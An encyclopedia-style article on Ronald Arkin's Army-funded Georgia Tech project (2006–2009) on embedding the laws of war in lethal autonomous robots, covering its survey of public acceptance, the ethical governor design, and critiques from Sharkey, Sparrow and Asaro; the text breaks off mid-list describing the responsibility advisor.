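# Georgia Tech's Army-funded project on ethics for lethal autonomous robots, 2006 to 2009

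## The project, its funding and the people who worked on it

"An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment" was a research project on robots that can kill, funded by the US Army Research Office and run at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta from 2006 to 2009. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who directed the university's Mobile Robot Laboratory, led it. He wanted to know what people think of machines that use lethal force, and whether an engineer could build the laws of war into such a machine so that it would hold its fire when the law required. The project used an online survey to study opinion. The engineering work produced a long technical report in 2007, *Governing Lethal Behavior: Embedding Ethics in a Hybrid Deliberative/Reactive Robot Architecture*, and then three software prototypes, which Arkin and his students described in 2009 and ran in simulation.

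### The award and its purpose

Georgia Tech announced the award on 14 July 2006. According to the university's *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006), Arkin was to receive $290,000 over three years from the Department of Defense. The money came from the department's Army Research Office in North Carolina, under contract W911NF-06-1-0252. The office funds basic research outside the Army, much of it in universities. At a little under $100,000 a year, the award could support some students part-time and a small share of a professor's time.

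In his proposal, Arkin promised robots that "can perhaps act more humanely than humans do under highly stressful conditions", warnings to commanders in the field about the ethical consequences of their decisions, and a design that settles accountability from the start. The announcement cited Abu Ghraib, the prison near Baghdad where American soldiers had abused Iraqi detainees, as an example of human failure. A year later, in *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, Arkin and Moshkina added Haditha, the Iraqi town where US Marines killed 24 civilians in 2005. Besides the moral argument, they made the practical one that such crimes increase the danger to American troops and damage the country's image abroad. The abstract of the project's final report repeats the three promises almost word for word but doesn't mention Abu Ghraib.

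The project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), listed two objectives. One was to gauge opinion on lethal autonomous systems among the military, robotics researchers, policymakers and the general public. The other was to put an ethical code inside a robot's controller, so that the robot would follow the laws of war, its rules of engagement and the military's code of conduct. Arkin called this code an "artificial conscience", but he meant only a set of limits that the rest of the robot's software could not cross. The limits came from existing law and military orders, and nobody expected the robot to work out right and wrong for itself.

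Arkin and Moshkina assumed that war would continue and that armies would keep moving toward autonomous weapons. They wrote that they had deliberately taken no formal position on whether this was appropriate, and the question of whether anyone should build such robots at all was outside the project's scope. Arkin was already giving talks on the software design in September 2007, while the survey of public opinion was still open.

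### The law and the software

The project's work refers throughout to the laws of war and rules of engagement. The laws of war are international laws, such as the Geneva Conventions, that limit how armies may fight. They bind every side, whoever started the war. Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority that specify when, where and against whom soldiers may use force in a given mission. They can be stricter than the law, and they change from one operation to the next.

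Three requirements of the laws of war matter most here. Discrimination means telling combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and protected places, such as hospitals. Military necessity means that an attack must serve a real military advantage. Proportionality limits the incidental harm to civilians that an attacker may expect to cause. In a set of lecture slides, *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Arkin (2014) quotes the US Army's test that such losses "must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage".

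Suppose an ammunition truck stands outside a clinic. A pilot has to tell the truck from the ambulances (discrimination), judge whether destroying it would bring a real advantage (military necessity), and weigh that advantage against the patients the blast would probably kill (proportionality). The rules of engagement may forbid any strike within a certain distance of a clinic, which would settle the matter sooner. These tasks differ greatly in how hard they are to program. To enforce a minimum distance, a program only has to check a number. Discrimination depends on how well the robot's sensors and recognition software work. Proportionality is harder still, because it requires comparing civilian deaths with military advantage, which have no common unit.

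The remaining terms come from robotics. A robot's architecture is the overall plan of its control software. In a reactive design, simple behaviors tie what the robot senses directly to what it does, such as turning right when an obstacle appears on the left. This is fast and needs no map. A deliberative design builds a model of the world and reasons about it before acting, which allows planning but takes time. A hybrid deliberative/reactive architecture combines the two, with a planning layer that chooses the route and decides which behaviors to switch on, and behaviors that steer the robot from moment to moment.

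In this arrangement, the fast layer can produce a lethal act that the planner never considered, so checking only the plans for legality would miss it. Arkin's design therefore includes an ethical governor, a component between the behaviors and the weapons that checks each proposed lethal act before the robot carries it out.

### Armed robots in 2006 and 2007

Arkin's 2007 report lists several existing armed robotic systems, among them SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle that could carry a machine gun or a heavy rifle; the Reaper, the US Air Force's armed drone; and a sentry robot that South Korea had developed for its border with the North. Human operators controlled the weapons on SWORDS and the Reaper, but Arkin's slides describe an automatic mode in which the Korean robot could decide to fire on its own. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin (2007) also mentioned armed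 unmanned systems on the Israeli-Palestinian border, and thought it likely that humans would gradually move "further and further out of the loop".

In the defense authorization act of 2000, Congress set targets for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The Army was planning a large modernization program, Future Combat Systems, which Arkin and Moshkina expected to include armed ground robots. An unmanned vehicle can be remotely controlled rather than autonomous, but Arkin's 2007 report also cites a call for proposals in which the Army asked contractors to consider fully autonomous engagement, with no human intervening before the robot fires. At the same time, the Army was paying Georgia Tech to work out what limits such a robot would need.

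The Navy was also paying for research on this question. In December 2008, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) delivered *Autonomous Military Robotics* to the Office of Naval Research, which had supported them with two awards, N00014-07-1-1152 and N00014-08-1-1209. All three worked at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo. Their report broadly surveys law, ethical theory and technological risk, and includes no software. They wrote it to guide research on military robots responsibly, not to hold it back. They had noticed that the Pentagon's official roadmap for unmanned systems for 2007 to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics".

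The Cal Poly project was not independent of Arkin's. Lin and colleagues thank Arkin for discussions, along with critics of his such as the philosopher Robert Sparrow, and George Bekey had edited a book on robots with Arkin in the 1990s. More important, the Cal Poly team adopted Arkin's standard of success. They agreed that the goal should be a robot that does better than human soldiers, above all by committing fewer war crimes, rather than an infallibly ethical one. They thought this "a low standard to satisfy", though a profoundly important one. Because they took the standard from Arkin, their agreement adds little independent support for it.

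Military funding raises the worry that the research may serve to make the weapons respectable. Arkin included this objection, "Co-opting of effort by military for justification", in a list of reasons against autonomy in his 2014 slides. In the same slides, he listed the military's actual motives for buying robots: needing fewer soldiers, fighting over larger areas, striking further and losing fewer of its own people. Reducing ethical violations did "not yet appear anywhere" among them, he noted, eight years after the Army had begun to pay him to work on it.

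### The staff and their work

By 2006 Arkin had spent twenty years working on intelligent autonomous systems, with a heavy emphasis on military uses. His past funders included DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and he had worked on its Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle program. He had also consulted for Foster-Miller, the company that built SWORDS, and written a textbook on behavior-based robotics, the design approach behind the reactive half of a hybrid architecture. According to his biographical note in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he was at a laboratory in Toulouse until August 2006, so he was still in France when Georgia Tech announced the award.

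According to the final report, the contract paid for a tenth of Arkin's time, half the time of each of three graduate students (Lilia Moshkina, Patrick Ulam and Alan Wagner), and 38% of the time of an undergraduate, Brittany Duncan. These shares add up to about two full-time posts. They probably did not all apply for the whole three years, given the size of the award and the dates on the publications. Moshkina's name is on papers from 2007 and 2008, and the other three students' names appear only in 2009.

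The lists of authors also show fairly well who did what. Moshkina worked on the survey. She was the first author of the report on its results and of a later paper on the roboticists' answers, by Moshkina and Arkin, in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. Arkin alone signed the 2007 report on the software design, so the theory seems to have been mainly his. The students came in again when the laboratory turned the design into programs:

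- Ulam and Duncan worked with Arkin on the ethical governor.
- Ulam worked with him on the ethical adaptor, which makes the robot more restrictive after an act that turns out to be wrong, by means of a numerical model of guilt.
- Wagner and Duncan worked with him on the responsibility advisor, which tells human operators what they are answerable for and has them accept it explicitly. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe this prototype.

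All three ran in MissionLab, the laboratory's own software for specifying and simulating robot missions. According to the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, a user gives MissionLab a general plan, and the software carries it out with several physical or simulated robots at once. The team used a simulated fixed-wing drone for the ethical governor.

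### From the survey to the final report

Arkin and Moshkina planned to do the survey in the first year and work on the software in the second and third. The team roughly followed this order.

| Date | Event or publication |
|---|---|
| July 2006 | The contract begins, and Georgia Tech announces the award |
| April 2007 | Arkin speaks on lethality and autonomous robots at a workshop on roboethics in Rome |
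| June 2007 | Arkin and Moshkina present the survey's design in Las Vegas |
| October 2007 | The survey closes |
| 2007 | Two technical reports: Moshkina and Arkin on the survey's results, and Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior* |
| January to March 2008 | Three conference papers by Arkin present the 2007 report in parts |
| June 2008 | Moshkina and Arkin present the roboticists' answers in Fredericton, Canada |
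| 2009 | Technical reports on the responsibility advisor, the ethical governor and the ethical adaptor |
| May 2009 | Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* |
| 24 September 2009 | The final report to the Army Research Office |

The 2007 report on the software is the central document. It contains the philosophy, the formal notation, the design and the test scenarios, but no working system, which came only with the prototypes two years later. Within months the security writer Bruce Schneier posted a notice of the report, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008), in which he called it "fascinating" and also long, at 117 pages. The 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, grew out of the same research and took the argument to a wider public. Routledge's page for the book quotes Arkin telling *The New York Times* in November 2008 that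 it was his "research hypothesis", as it had been when the project began, that robots can behave more ethically in battle than humans currently can.

Georgia Tech's *Ethical Guide for Robot Warriors in the Works* (2009), a news item from the month of the book's publication, describes the ethical governor as a package of software and hardware "that tells robots when and what to fire". This nearly reverses the governor's role. Other parts of the robot's software propose the lethal act, and the governor can block or change it.

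The records conflict on two dates. The survey closed on 20 October 2007 according to the final report and on 27 October according to Moshkina and Arkin's own account, but the difference doesn't matter. The other conflict is within the final report. Its cover form lists the project as running for five months, from 1 July to 30 November 2006, while in the text Arkin writes that the team had completed all the goals of "this three-year project". The text must be right, because it matches the 2006 announcement and Arkin and Moshkina's 2007 paper, and most of the work in the final report dates from after November 2006. The end date on the form is probably a clerical error.

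In that report, Arkin counted one journal article, six conference papers, six technical reports and other manuscripts, and 26 talks from the project. Four of the talks were still to come when he filed the report. His audiences included an Army Science Board study on armed ground robots, a Navy weapons center in Virginia, the Royal United Services Institute in London and a regional conference of the United Methodist Church.

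Arkin continued this research after the contract ended. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, which draws mainly on the book, he repeats his case for the robots but still calls the laboratory's results "very preliminary and subject to major revision". By 2014 the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, was also paying him to develop an ethical architecture for health care, in work on Parkinson's disease.

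## Which uses of armed robots people found acceptable

To measure what people would accept, Moshkina and Arkin asked the same questions about a human soldier, a robot as an extension of the soldier, and an autonomous robot. A human soldier controls the robot as an extension, while the autonomous robot makes its own decisions, including decisions to use lethal force. Because the job was the same in all three cases, differences in the answers should reflect who was in control.

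Respondents rated, on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", whether it was acceptable to employ each fighter in crowd control, as a sentry, as a prison guard, in hostage rescue, in reconnaissance and in direct combat. They also rated whether it was acceptable for each fighter to "take human life" in open warfare and in covert operations, on home and on foreign territory. Moshkina and Arkin counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as acceptance. In case the order of the questions influenced the answers, they randomly assigned respondents to a version that began with the soldier or one that began with the autonomous robot. The order made no detectable difference among the roboticists, the only group they tested for this.

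Both sets of questions assumed a law-abiding robot. The questions about roles described the autonomous robot as "operating under the same rules of engagement as for a human soldier", and the questions about killing specified that the killing was consistent with the laws of war. Respondents were judging a robot that already worked as Arkin hoped his would. Anyone who rejected it either objected to letting a robot make the decision at all or didn't believe the assumption, and the answers don't show which.

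### Who answered

Moshkina and Arkin lacked the resources to mail the survey to a random sample, so they advertised it and let people ask for a link. They reached robotics researchers best, through a professional society's newsletter and magazine and through handouts at robotics events. For everyone else, they relied on online discussion groups, Arkin's talks, and press coverage in *The Economist*, *Der Spiegel* and elsewhere. They also wrote to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 replied.

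The survey drew 517 responses, of which 430 were complete enough to use. Of these 430 people, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking. The groups overlap: 27% of the roboticists, for example, also had military experience. The other 116 people had none of these backgrounds. Moshkina and Arkin called them the general public, but they were people who had come across the survey and asked to take it, not a random sample. The label "policymakers" is also loose, since at most 13 of the 69 could have been legislators who answered the direct mailing. Of all the respondents, 89% were men and 95% had a positive attitude toward technology.

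The people who quit partway through the survey are another source of bias. Of the 87 with incomplete answers, 43% stopped at the questions on roles and killing, and another 24% stopped right after the consent form. Moshkina and Arkin attribute this to discomfort with the subject. That is plausible, but the questions on roles and killing were also more laborious than the earlier ones, with three grids of six items each. If Moshkina and Arkin are right, the people who stayed were more tolerant of armed robots than those who left.

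This effect has an upper limit. About 37 people stopped at the questions on roles and killing. If all of them would have rejected the autonomous robot in every role, its average acceptance would fall from 51% to 47%. Counting all 87 as opponents would lower it to 43%. Self-selection is the more serious problem, because nobody knows how many people saw the advertisements and ignored them, or what those people thought.

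### Acceptance by role and situation

The table shows the share of all respondents who accepted each use, from the 2007 report by Moshkina and Arkin.

| Use | Human soldier | Robot as an extension | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Sentry | 88% | 87% | 73% |
| Hostage rescue | 92% | 74% | 41% |
| Direct combat | 81% | 68% | 40% |
| Prison guard | 79% | 63% | 40% |
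| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| **Average over roles** | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Killing in open warfare, home territory | 83% | 66% | 41% |
| Killing in open warfare, foreign territory | 72% | 60% | 38% |
| Killing in covert operations, foreign territory | 59% | 52% | 30% |
| Killing in covert operations, home territory | 58% | 46% | 22% |
| **Average over situations** | 68% | 56% | 33% |

Average acceptance across the roles fell by 12 points when a robot under human control replaced the soldier, and by another 22 when the robot took over the decisions. Acceptance of the autonomous robot was lowest among the general public, at 43%, and highest among policymakers, at 62%.

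Acceptance of reconnaissance hardly depended on who was in control, but for crowd control 78% accepted a soldier and only 30% an autonomous robot (21% among the public). Moshkina and Arkin suggested that people don't want robots where they expect force to be used with noncombatants. Hostage rescue fits this explanation well. It is violent, like direct combat, but innocent people are always close by, and the gap between the soldier and the autonomous robot was 51 points, the widest for any role, compared with 41 points in direct combat.

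The average of 51% includes reconnaissance and sentry duty, in which a robot may never fire a shot. Over the other four roles, average acceptance of the autonomous robot was only 38%. This is closer to another of the survey's main results, from its questions about killing: 56% of respondents rejected the taking of human life by an autonomous robot, 33% accepted it, and most of the rest were neutral.

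Average acceptance was lower in the questions about killing mainly because half of the situations were covert operations, which respondents disliked even when a human soldier carried them out. The average fell by 17 or 18 points for all three fighters. Moshkina and Arkin instead attributed the lower figures to the mention of taking human life, which appeared only in those questions. But the explicit mention of killing seems to have changed few minds, perhaps because people who are asked about combat think of killing anyway. In the closest match between the two sets of questions, 40% accepted an autonomous robot in direct combat and 39% accepted its killing people in open warfare.

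In the final report, Arkin told the Army that the results would help the military determine the "most effective and appropriate usage" of robotic weapons. The sample is too weak to rely on the percentages for that purpose. The ranking of the three fighters is more reliable, because the same people rated all three and every group put them in the same order on average. But respondents saw the three versions of each question together on one page, which may have encouraged them to rank the fighters, and reversing the order of the versions doesn't remove that effect.

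### Standards, orders and blame

Most respondents (66%) wanted to hold robots to higher ethical standards than soldiers, while 32% wanted the same standards and 2% wanted lower ones. The majority view agrees with Arkin's aim of a robot that behaves better than soldiers do.

Most respondents (59%) agreed that an autonomous robot should be able to refuse an order that it interprets as unethical, while 25% disagreed. Moshkina and Arkin concluded that people may care more about a robot behaving ethically than about keeping it under human control. This reads too much into the answer. Most respondents probably pictured a robot refusing an order to attack. A person can want a robot to be able to refuse to kill and also want a human to make every decision to kill. Few respondents accepted killing by an autonomous robot, so many probably wanted both.

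If an autonomous robot killed someone in error, 77% of respondents would hold higher military authorities responsible to a significant or very significant extent, and 71% would hold the robot's designer responsible to that extent. About 40% said the same of the robot itself, but just as many held it "not at all" responsible. When the robot was an extension of the soldier, 89% blamed the soldier in control and 18% blamed the robot. Moshkina and Arkin did not ask what blaming a robot would mean in practice.

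Most respondents (69%) thought that military robots would make wars easier to start, including 62% of those with military experience. Only 5% thought that wars would become harder to start. Saving soldiers' lives was the benefit respondents recognized most often (79%). Arkin's case for the robots depended on their sparing civilians, but even in this technology-friendly sample, more people saw the risk to civilian lives as a significant concern (67%) than saw saving civilian lives as a significant benefit (53%).

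### The roboticists and the American difference

Moshkina and Arkin ran statistical tests only on the answers from roboticists, the group they thought they had covered best, and presented the results in a separate 2008 paper. They scored the answers from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree) and used analysis of variance, which checks whether averages differ by more than chance would explain. Across the roles, the average was 1.8 for the soldier, 2.1 for the robot as an extension and 2.8 for the autonomous robot. For killing, the averages were 2.3, 2.7 and 3.5, so the roboticists leaned toward rejecting an autonomous robot that kills. Reconnaissance was again the exception, with the roboticists preferring the robot as an extension and rating the soldier and the autonomous robot equally.

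Roboticists who grew up in the United States were much more accepting than those who grew up elsewhere. Averaged over all three fighters, the Americans scored 2.4 on killing and the others 3.3. That gap of 0.9 is slightly wider than the gap between the robot as an extension, where a human decides to shoot, and the autonomous robot, which decides for itself. The Americans were also less willing to let a robot refuse an unethical order (3.0 against 2.3). According to Moshkina and Arkin, they were less inclined to demand higher standards of robots or to blame anyone for lethal errors, and less convinced that robots would make wars easier to start.

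The American difference may partly reflect familiarity with guns. Roboticists with more experience of firearms also scored 2.4 on killing, and those with less scored 3.3. Moshkina and Arkin analyzed upbringing and firearms experience separately, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to nationality. The tests rule out chance as an explanation for the differences among these 234 people, but they don't correct for self-selection, and the roboticists volunteered just as everyone else did.

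In the table in Moshkina and Arkin's 2007 report, the share of roboticists who would let a robot refuse an unethical order adds up to 56%. Their 2008 paper gives 66%, which is probably wrong because only the lower figure fits the overall result of 59% and the other groups' answers.

### Later polls

As far as Moshkina and Arkin knew, theirs was the first formal survey of its kind. Pollsters have since asked broader samples similar questions. In a March 2026 Morning Consult poll of 2,200 American adults, 73% thought US military policy should require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill, and about one in eight thought it should not. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, commissioned the poll and published the results in its *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026). Moshkina and Arkin didn't ask about human approval directly,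 so the percentages can't be compared with theirs, but most people in both samples opposed leaving the decision to kill to a machine.

In a Fox News poll taken in the fifth week of the 2026 Iran conflict, nearly two-thirds of American voters were uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons, and 93% wanted a human to make the final decision when a strike could kill people. Opinion also depends on whether other countries develop these weapons, which Moshkina and Arkin didn't ask about. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it, but support rose to 53% if other nations developed them first.

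In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) came closest to repeating the 2007 design. They asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they were lethal and in how much the machine decided. The samples roughly matched each country's adult internet users in age, gender and region. In every country, the least popular use was a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Jungherr and colleagues note that they described the system as defensive, which probably made it easier to accept. The nearest equivalent in the 2007 survey is the sentry, a role in which 73% accepted an autonomous robot.

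## Whether robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers

Moshkina and Arkin had asked their respondents to imagine a robot that obeyed the laws of war. In the 2007 report on the software, Arkin argued that engineers could eventually build one, and that it might behave better than human soldiers do. His argument runs as follows:

1. Armies will deploy lethal autonomous robots, whatever anyone thinks of them.
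2. Human soldiers often break the laws of war, even when the military has trained them not to.
3. Robots could in time obey those laws more reliably than soldiers do.
4. Engineers should therefore build compliance with the law into the robots.

In his later article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin is convinced that robots "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing", though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. His claim would hold even if robots sometimes killed civilians unlawfully, as long as soldiers in the same circumstances did so more often.

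If armies are going to deploy these robots anyway, it makes sense to build legal limits into them, even if they turn out worse than soldiers at obeying the laws of war. That conclusion depends on only one of the three premises. But Arkin also thinks the robots are worth pursuing for the sake of civilians, and that argument depends on the claims about soldiers and robots as well.

### Whether armies will deploy them anyway

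Arkin thought the deployment of autonomous robots was inevitable because armies had so many practical reasons to want them. Besides sparing soldiers, robots could cost less, operate for longer, engage targets faster and be immune to chemical and biological weapons. Several armed robots were already in service in 2007, most under human control.

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *How Just Could a Robot War Be?*, a 2007 talk that he published the following year, that leaders who can send robots instead of soldiers will lose fewer of their own people and so will meet less resistance at home to starting a war. Even robots that always obeyed the laws of war could then do harm by making possible a war that would not otherwise have happened. Arkin, whose own subject was conduct within a war rather than the decision to start one, has replied that any weapon that gives one side a large advantage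 has this effect, so the objection applies to military research in general and not specifically to robots.

The reply is fair, but it doesn't remove the problem. If robots halved the number of civilians killed unlawfully in each war but made wars more than twice as common, more civilians would die unlawfully than before, and many others would die in lawful attacks. Nobody knows the size of either effect, although most of the survey's respondents expected wars to become easier to start.

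The premise has held up fairly well as a prediction. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays a report in *New Scientist*, a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that its drones had killed two Russian soldiers with no human in the loop. In a one-off test two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown toward the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Ukraine's rules still prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Two months after the first article, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the event as unconfirmed. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had found object-recognition software in the drone's wreckage.

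The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. A new command like this needs authorization from Congress. The mission statement Vincent quotes is about building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". An unmanned drone may still have a remote pilot, so the plan is better evidence that armed robots will spread than that they will make their own decisions to kill. The statement does not mention the laws of war, which fits Arkin's complaint in 2014 that the military was not buying robots to reduce violations.

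Governments could still restrict these weapons. At a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they didn't commit to the binding rules that the UN Secretary-General and many countries wanted. The conference works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

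Most countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which also kill without a human decision at the time. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European countries left after Russia invaded Ukraine. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably also fail to bind the countries doing most to develop them, so Arkin was probably right to plan for deployment. Deployment has come more slowly than he and Moshkina expected in 2007. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently had so far been used only in a few cases.

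### How soldiers behave

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers came from a survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office, dated November 2006. About 10% of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant damaging Iraqi property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Over a third thought that the military should allow torture to save a comrade's life or to obtain important information, and 17% thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. On other questions the two services differed:

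| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

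These figures are disturbing, and people may well underreport their own misconduct. But they don't measure how often soldiers kill unlawfully, which is what Arkin's comparison depends on. The 10% includes people who damaged property but injured no one. "Did not agree" also covers respondents who were undecided about reporting a comrade. Arkin cites a study of Vietnam veterans with a similar problem. All the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. Many men can witness the same crime, so the share who saw one is weak evidence of how many committed one.

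The survey is more useful on the causes of violations. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants, and violations were more common among those who had lost a member of their team. Neither anger nor loss would influence a robot. However, more than a quarter of the troops had faced situations in which they didn't know what was right despite their ethical training, and a robot's programmers would have to decide such cases in advance. Arkin also lists unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure for a high body count as explanations for war crimes. These are failures of command, and they could affect a robot that received its rules from the same commanders.

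### Why a robot might do better

Arkin gave six reasons to expect better conduct from robots eventually:

- A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait, or sacrifice itself, when it is unsure of a target. A frightened soldier may shoot first.
- Engineers can give it sensors that observe a battlefield better than human eyes and ears, such as radar that penetrates walls.
- It can work without the fear, anger and frustration that cloud soldiers' judgment.
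- It can avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thought this had contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988.
- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- In a team with soldiers, it could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations, and its presence alone might prevent some.

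The argument about self-protection is the most convincing. Soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defense. Arkin and colleagues want to rule out that excuse with a robot that puts civilian lives above its own survival. They concede there is no guarantee that an army would ask for such a robot. An expensive robot may also carry weapons or software that its owners don't want to lose.

But a human who controls a robot from a safe distance doesn't need to shoot first either, and can use all the same sensors. A robot also doesn't need a weapon to monitor soldiers. An army could get these benefits by using the robot as an extension of the soldier and leaving the decision to kill with a person. The reasons that favor a fully autonomous robot are its freedom from emotion, resistance to scenario fulfillment and speed. Arkin responds to the case for remote control by citing reports that blamed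 drone operators for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. He also worries that distance produces "numbed killing", in which operators no longer feel that their victims are people.

Emotions also restrain soldiers. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at enemy positions in an engagement. Historians have since disputed Marshall's figures, but if many people are reluctant to kill, that reluctance must protect some civilians. A robot without anger would also lack this reluctance, so its restraint would depend entirely on the quality of its rules. A robot need not suffer from scenario fulfillment, but software also makes mistakes. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one over Iraq after misidentifying them as missiles.

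### Whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian

A robot can obey the laws of war only if it can distinguish lawful targets from everyone else. Arkin admitted in the 2007 report that robots were still far from doing this reliably. In his later article, he listed it among the "daunting problems remaining" and judged it "too early to tell" whether the whole venture would succeed.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, argued in several articles, including *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), that better sensors would not be enough for robots to distinguish civilians from combatants. A program would also need a definition of a civilian, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines one only as a person who is not a combatant. Where fighters wear no uniforms, soldiers have to work out what people are doing and why. Software may be able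 to detect a rifle, but that isn't enough to determine whether its owner is an insurgent or a farmer guarding his sheep. Sharkey also objected to calling such machines humane, because the word suggests an understanding that they don't have.

Arkin agreed that the robots of the time couldn't do this, but he saw no proof that robots never would. He also had a more modest use in mind than Sharkey's examples imply. The robots would work alongside soldiers in narrow situations with few civilians, and hold their fire when in doubt. He later supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met the legal standard, and opposed a permanent ban as premature.

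Holding fire in doubtful cases would help a great deal, but only if the robot can recognize them. Recognition software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. A robot with a very strict confidence threshold for firing would make fewer such errors but also fire less often at real enemies, which gives commanders a reason to relax the threshold.

Evidence from the war in Ukraine mostly supports Sharkey's account of the difficulty. Drones with machine vision can store the image of a target and follow it after the radio link fails. But as of June 2025, they still relied on humans to distinguish targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise describes full autonomy as an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions to engage.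 The reported test near Bakhmut doesn't contradict this, because drones ordered to destroy everything they encounter don't have to discriminate. The people who choose the area have in effect already decided what to target.

General-purpose AI models also do badly. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that leading models marked civilians, medics and surrendering soldiers as targets in tests by the company Vals AI, which used mostly simulated images. Harvard's Belfer Center, however, considers it plausible that AI will reduce the misidentification of targets. It describes warning systems that look for civilians and the symbols on humanitarian sites, and can pause an attack when they detect a risk. Like Arkin's ethical governor, these systems can stop an attack, and an army could use them to check human decisions too.

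To test Arkin's claim, researchers would need to compare machines with soldiers in the same situations. The benchmark in Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) puts language models through simulated conflicts and measures how often they choose civilian targets and how many civilian casualties they tolerate. Soldiers could play through the same scenarios, although a simulation would leave out the fear and anger on which much of Arkin's case depends. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that the military is adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and that it is now being tested on the battlefield.

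### Who would answer for a robot's crimes

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, raised an objection that would apply however well robots could tell legitimate targets from others. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the crimes committed in it. Suppose an autonomous robot bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could say they had warned of its limits, and that a machine that makes its own choices will sometimes do what nobody intended. Its commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. Punishing the robot makes no sense, because a machine can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that, since it would be unfair to blame any of them, it is wrong to use such robots.

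Arkin and colleagues replied that militaries already use weapons that apply lethal force with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx, a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles automatically. Few people consider these unethical. They added that their robot is more predictable than Sparrow's because its limits are written rules that people can inspect. The software can change those rules from experience only after a mission ends, and the operator reviews the changes before the next one. If the robot does wrong, responsibility falls on the people who designed, deployed and commanded it.

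The responsibility advisor is meant to make those people accept this in advance. In the 2009 prototype, it works in five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training. A server, standing in for the military's information network, checks whether the operator has authorization.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a library of missions that a commander has already approved, and can look up each mission's history or rehearse it in simulation.
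3. The software shows the mission's obligations, the rules that require the robot to use lethal force, one at a time and in plain language. The operator clicks to acknowledge each one and then sees related cases from the news, with the laws that applied.
4. The software shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator acknowledges these in the same way.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the ethical governor.

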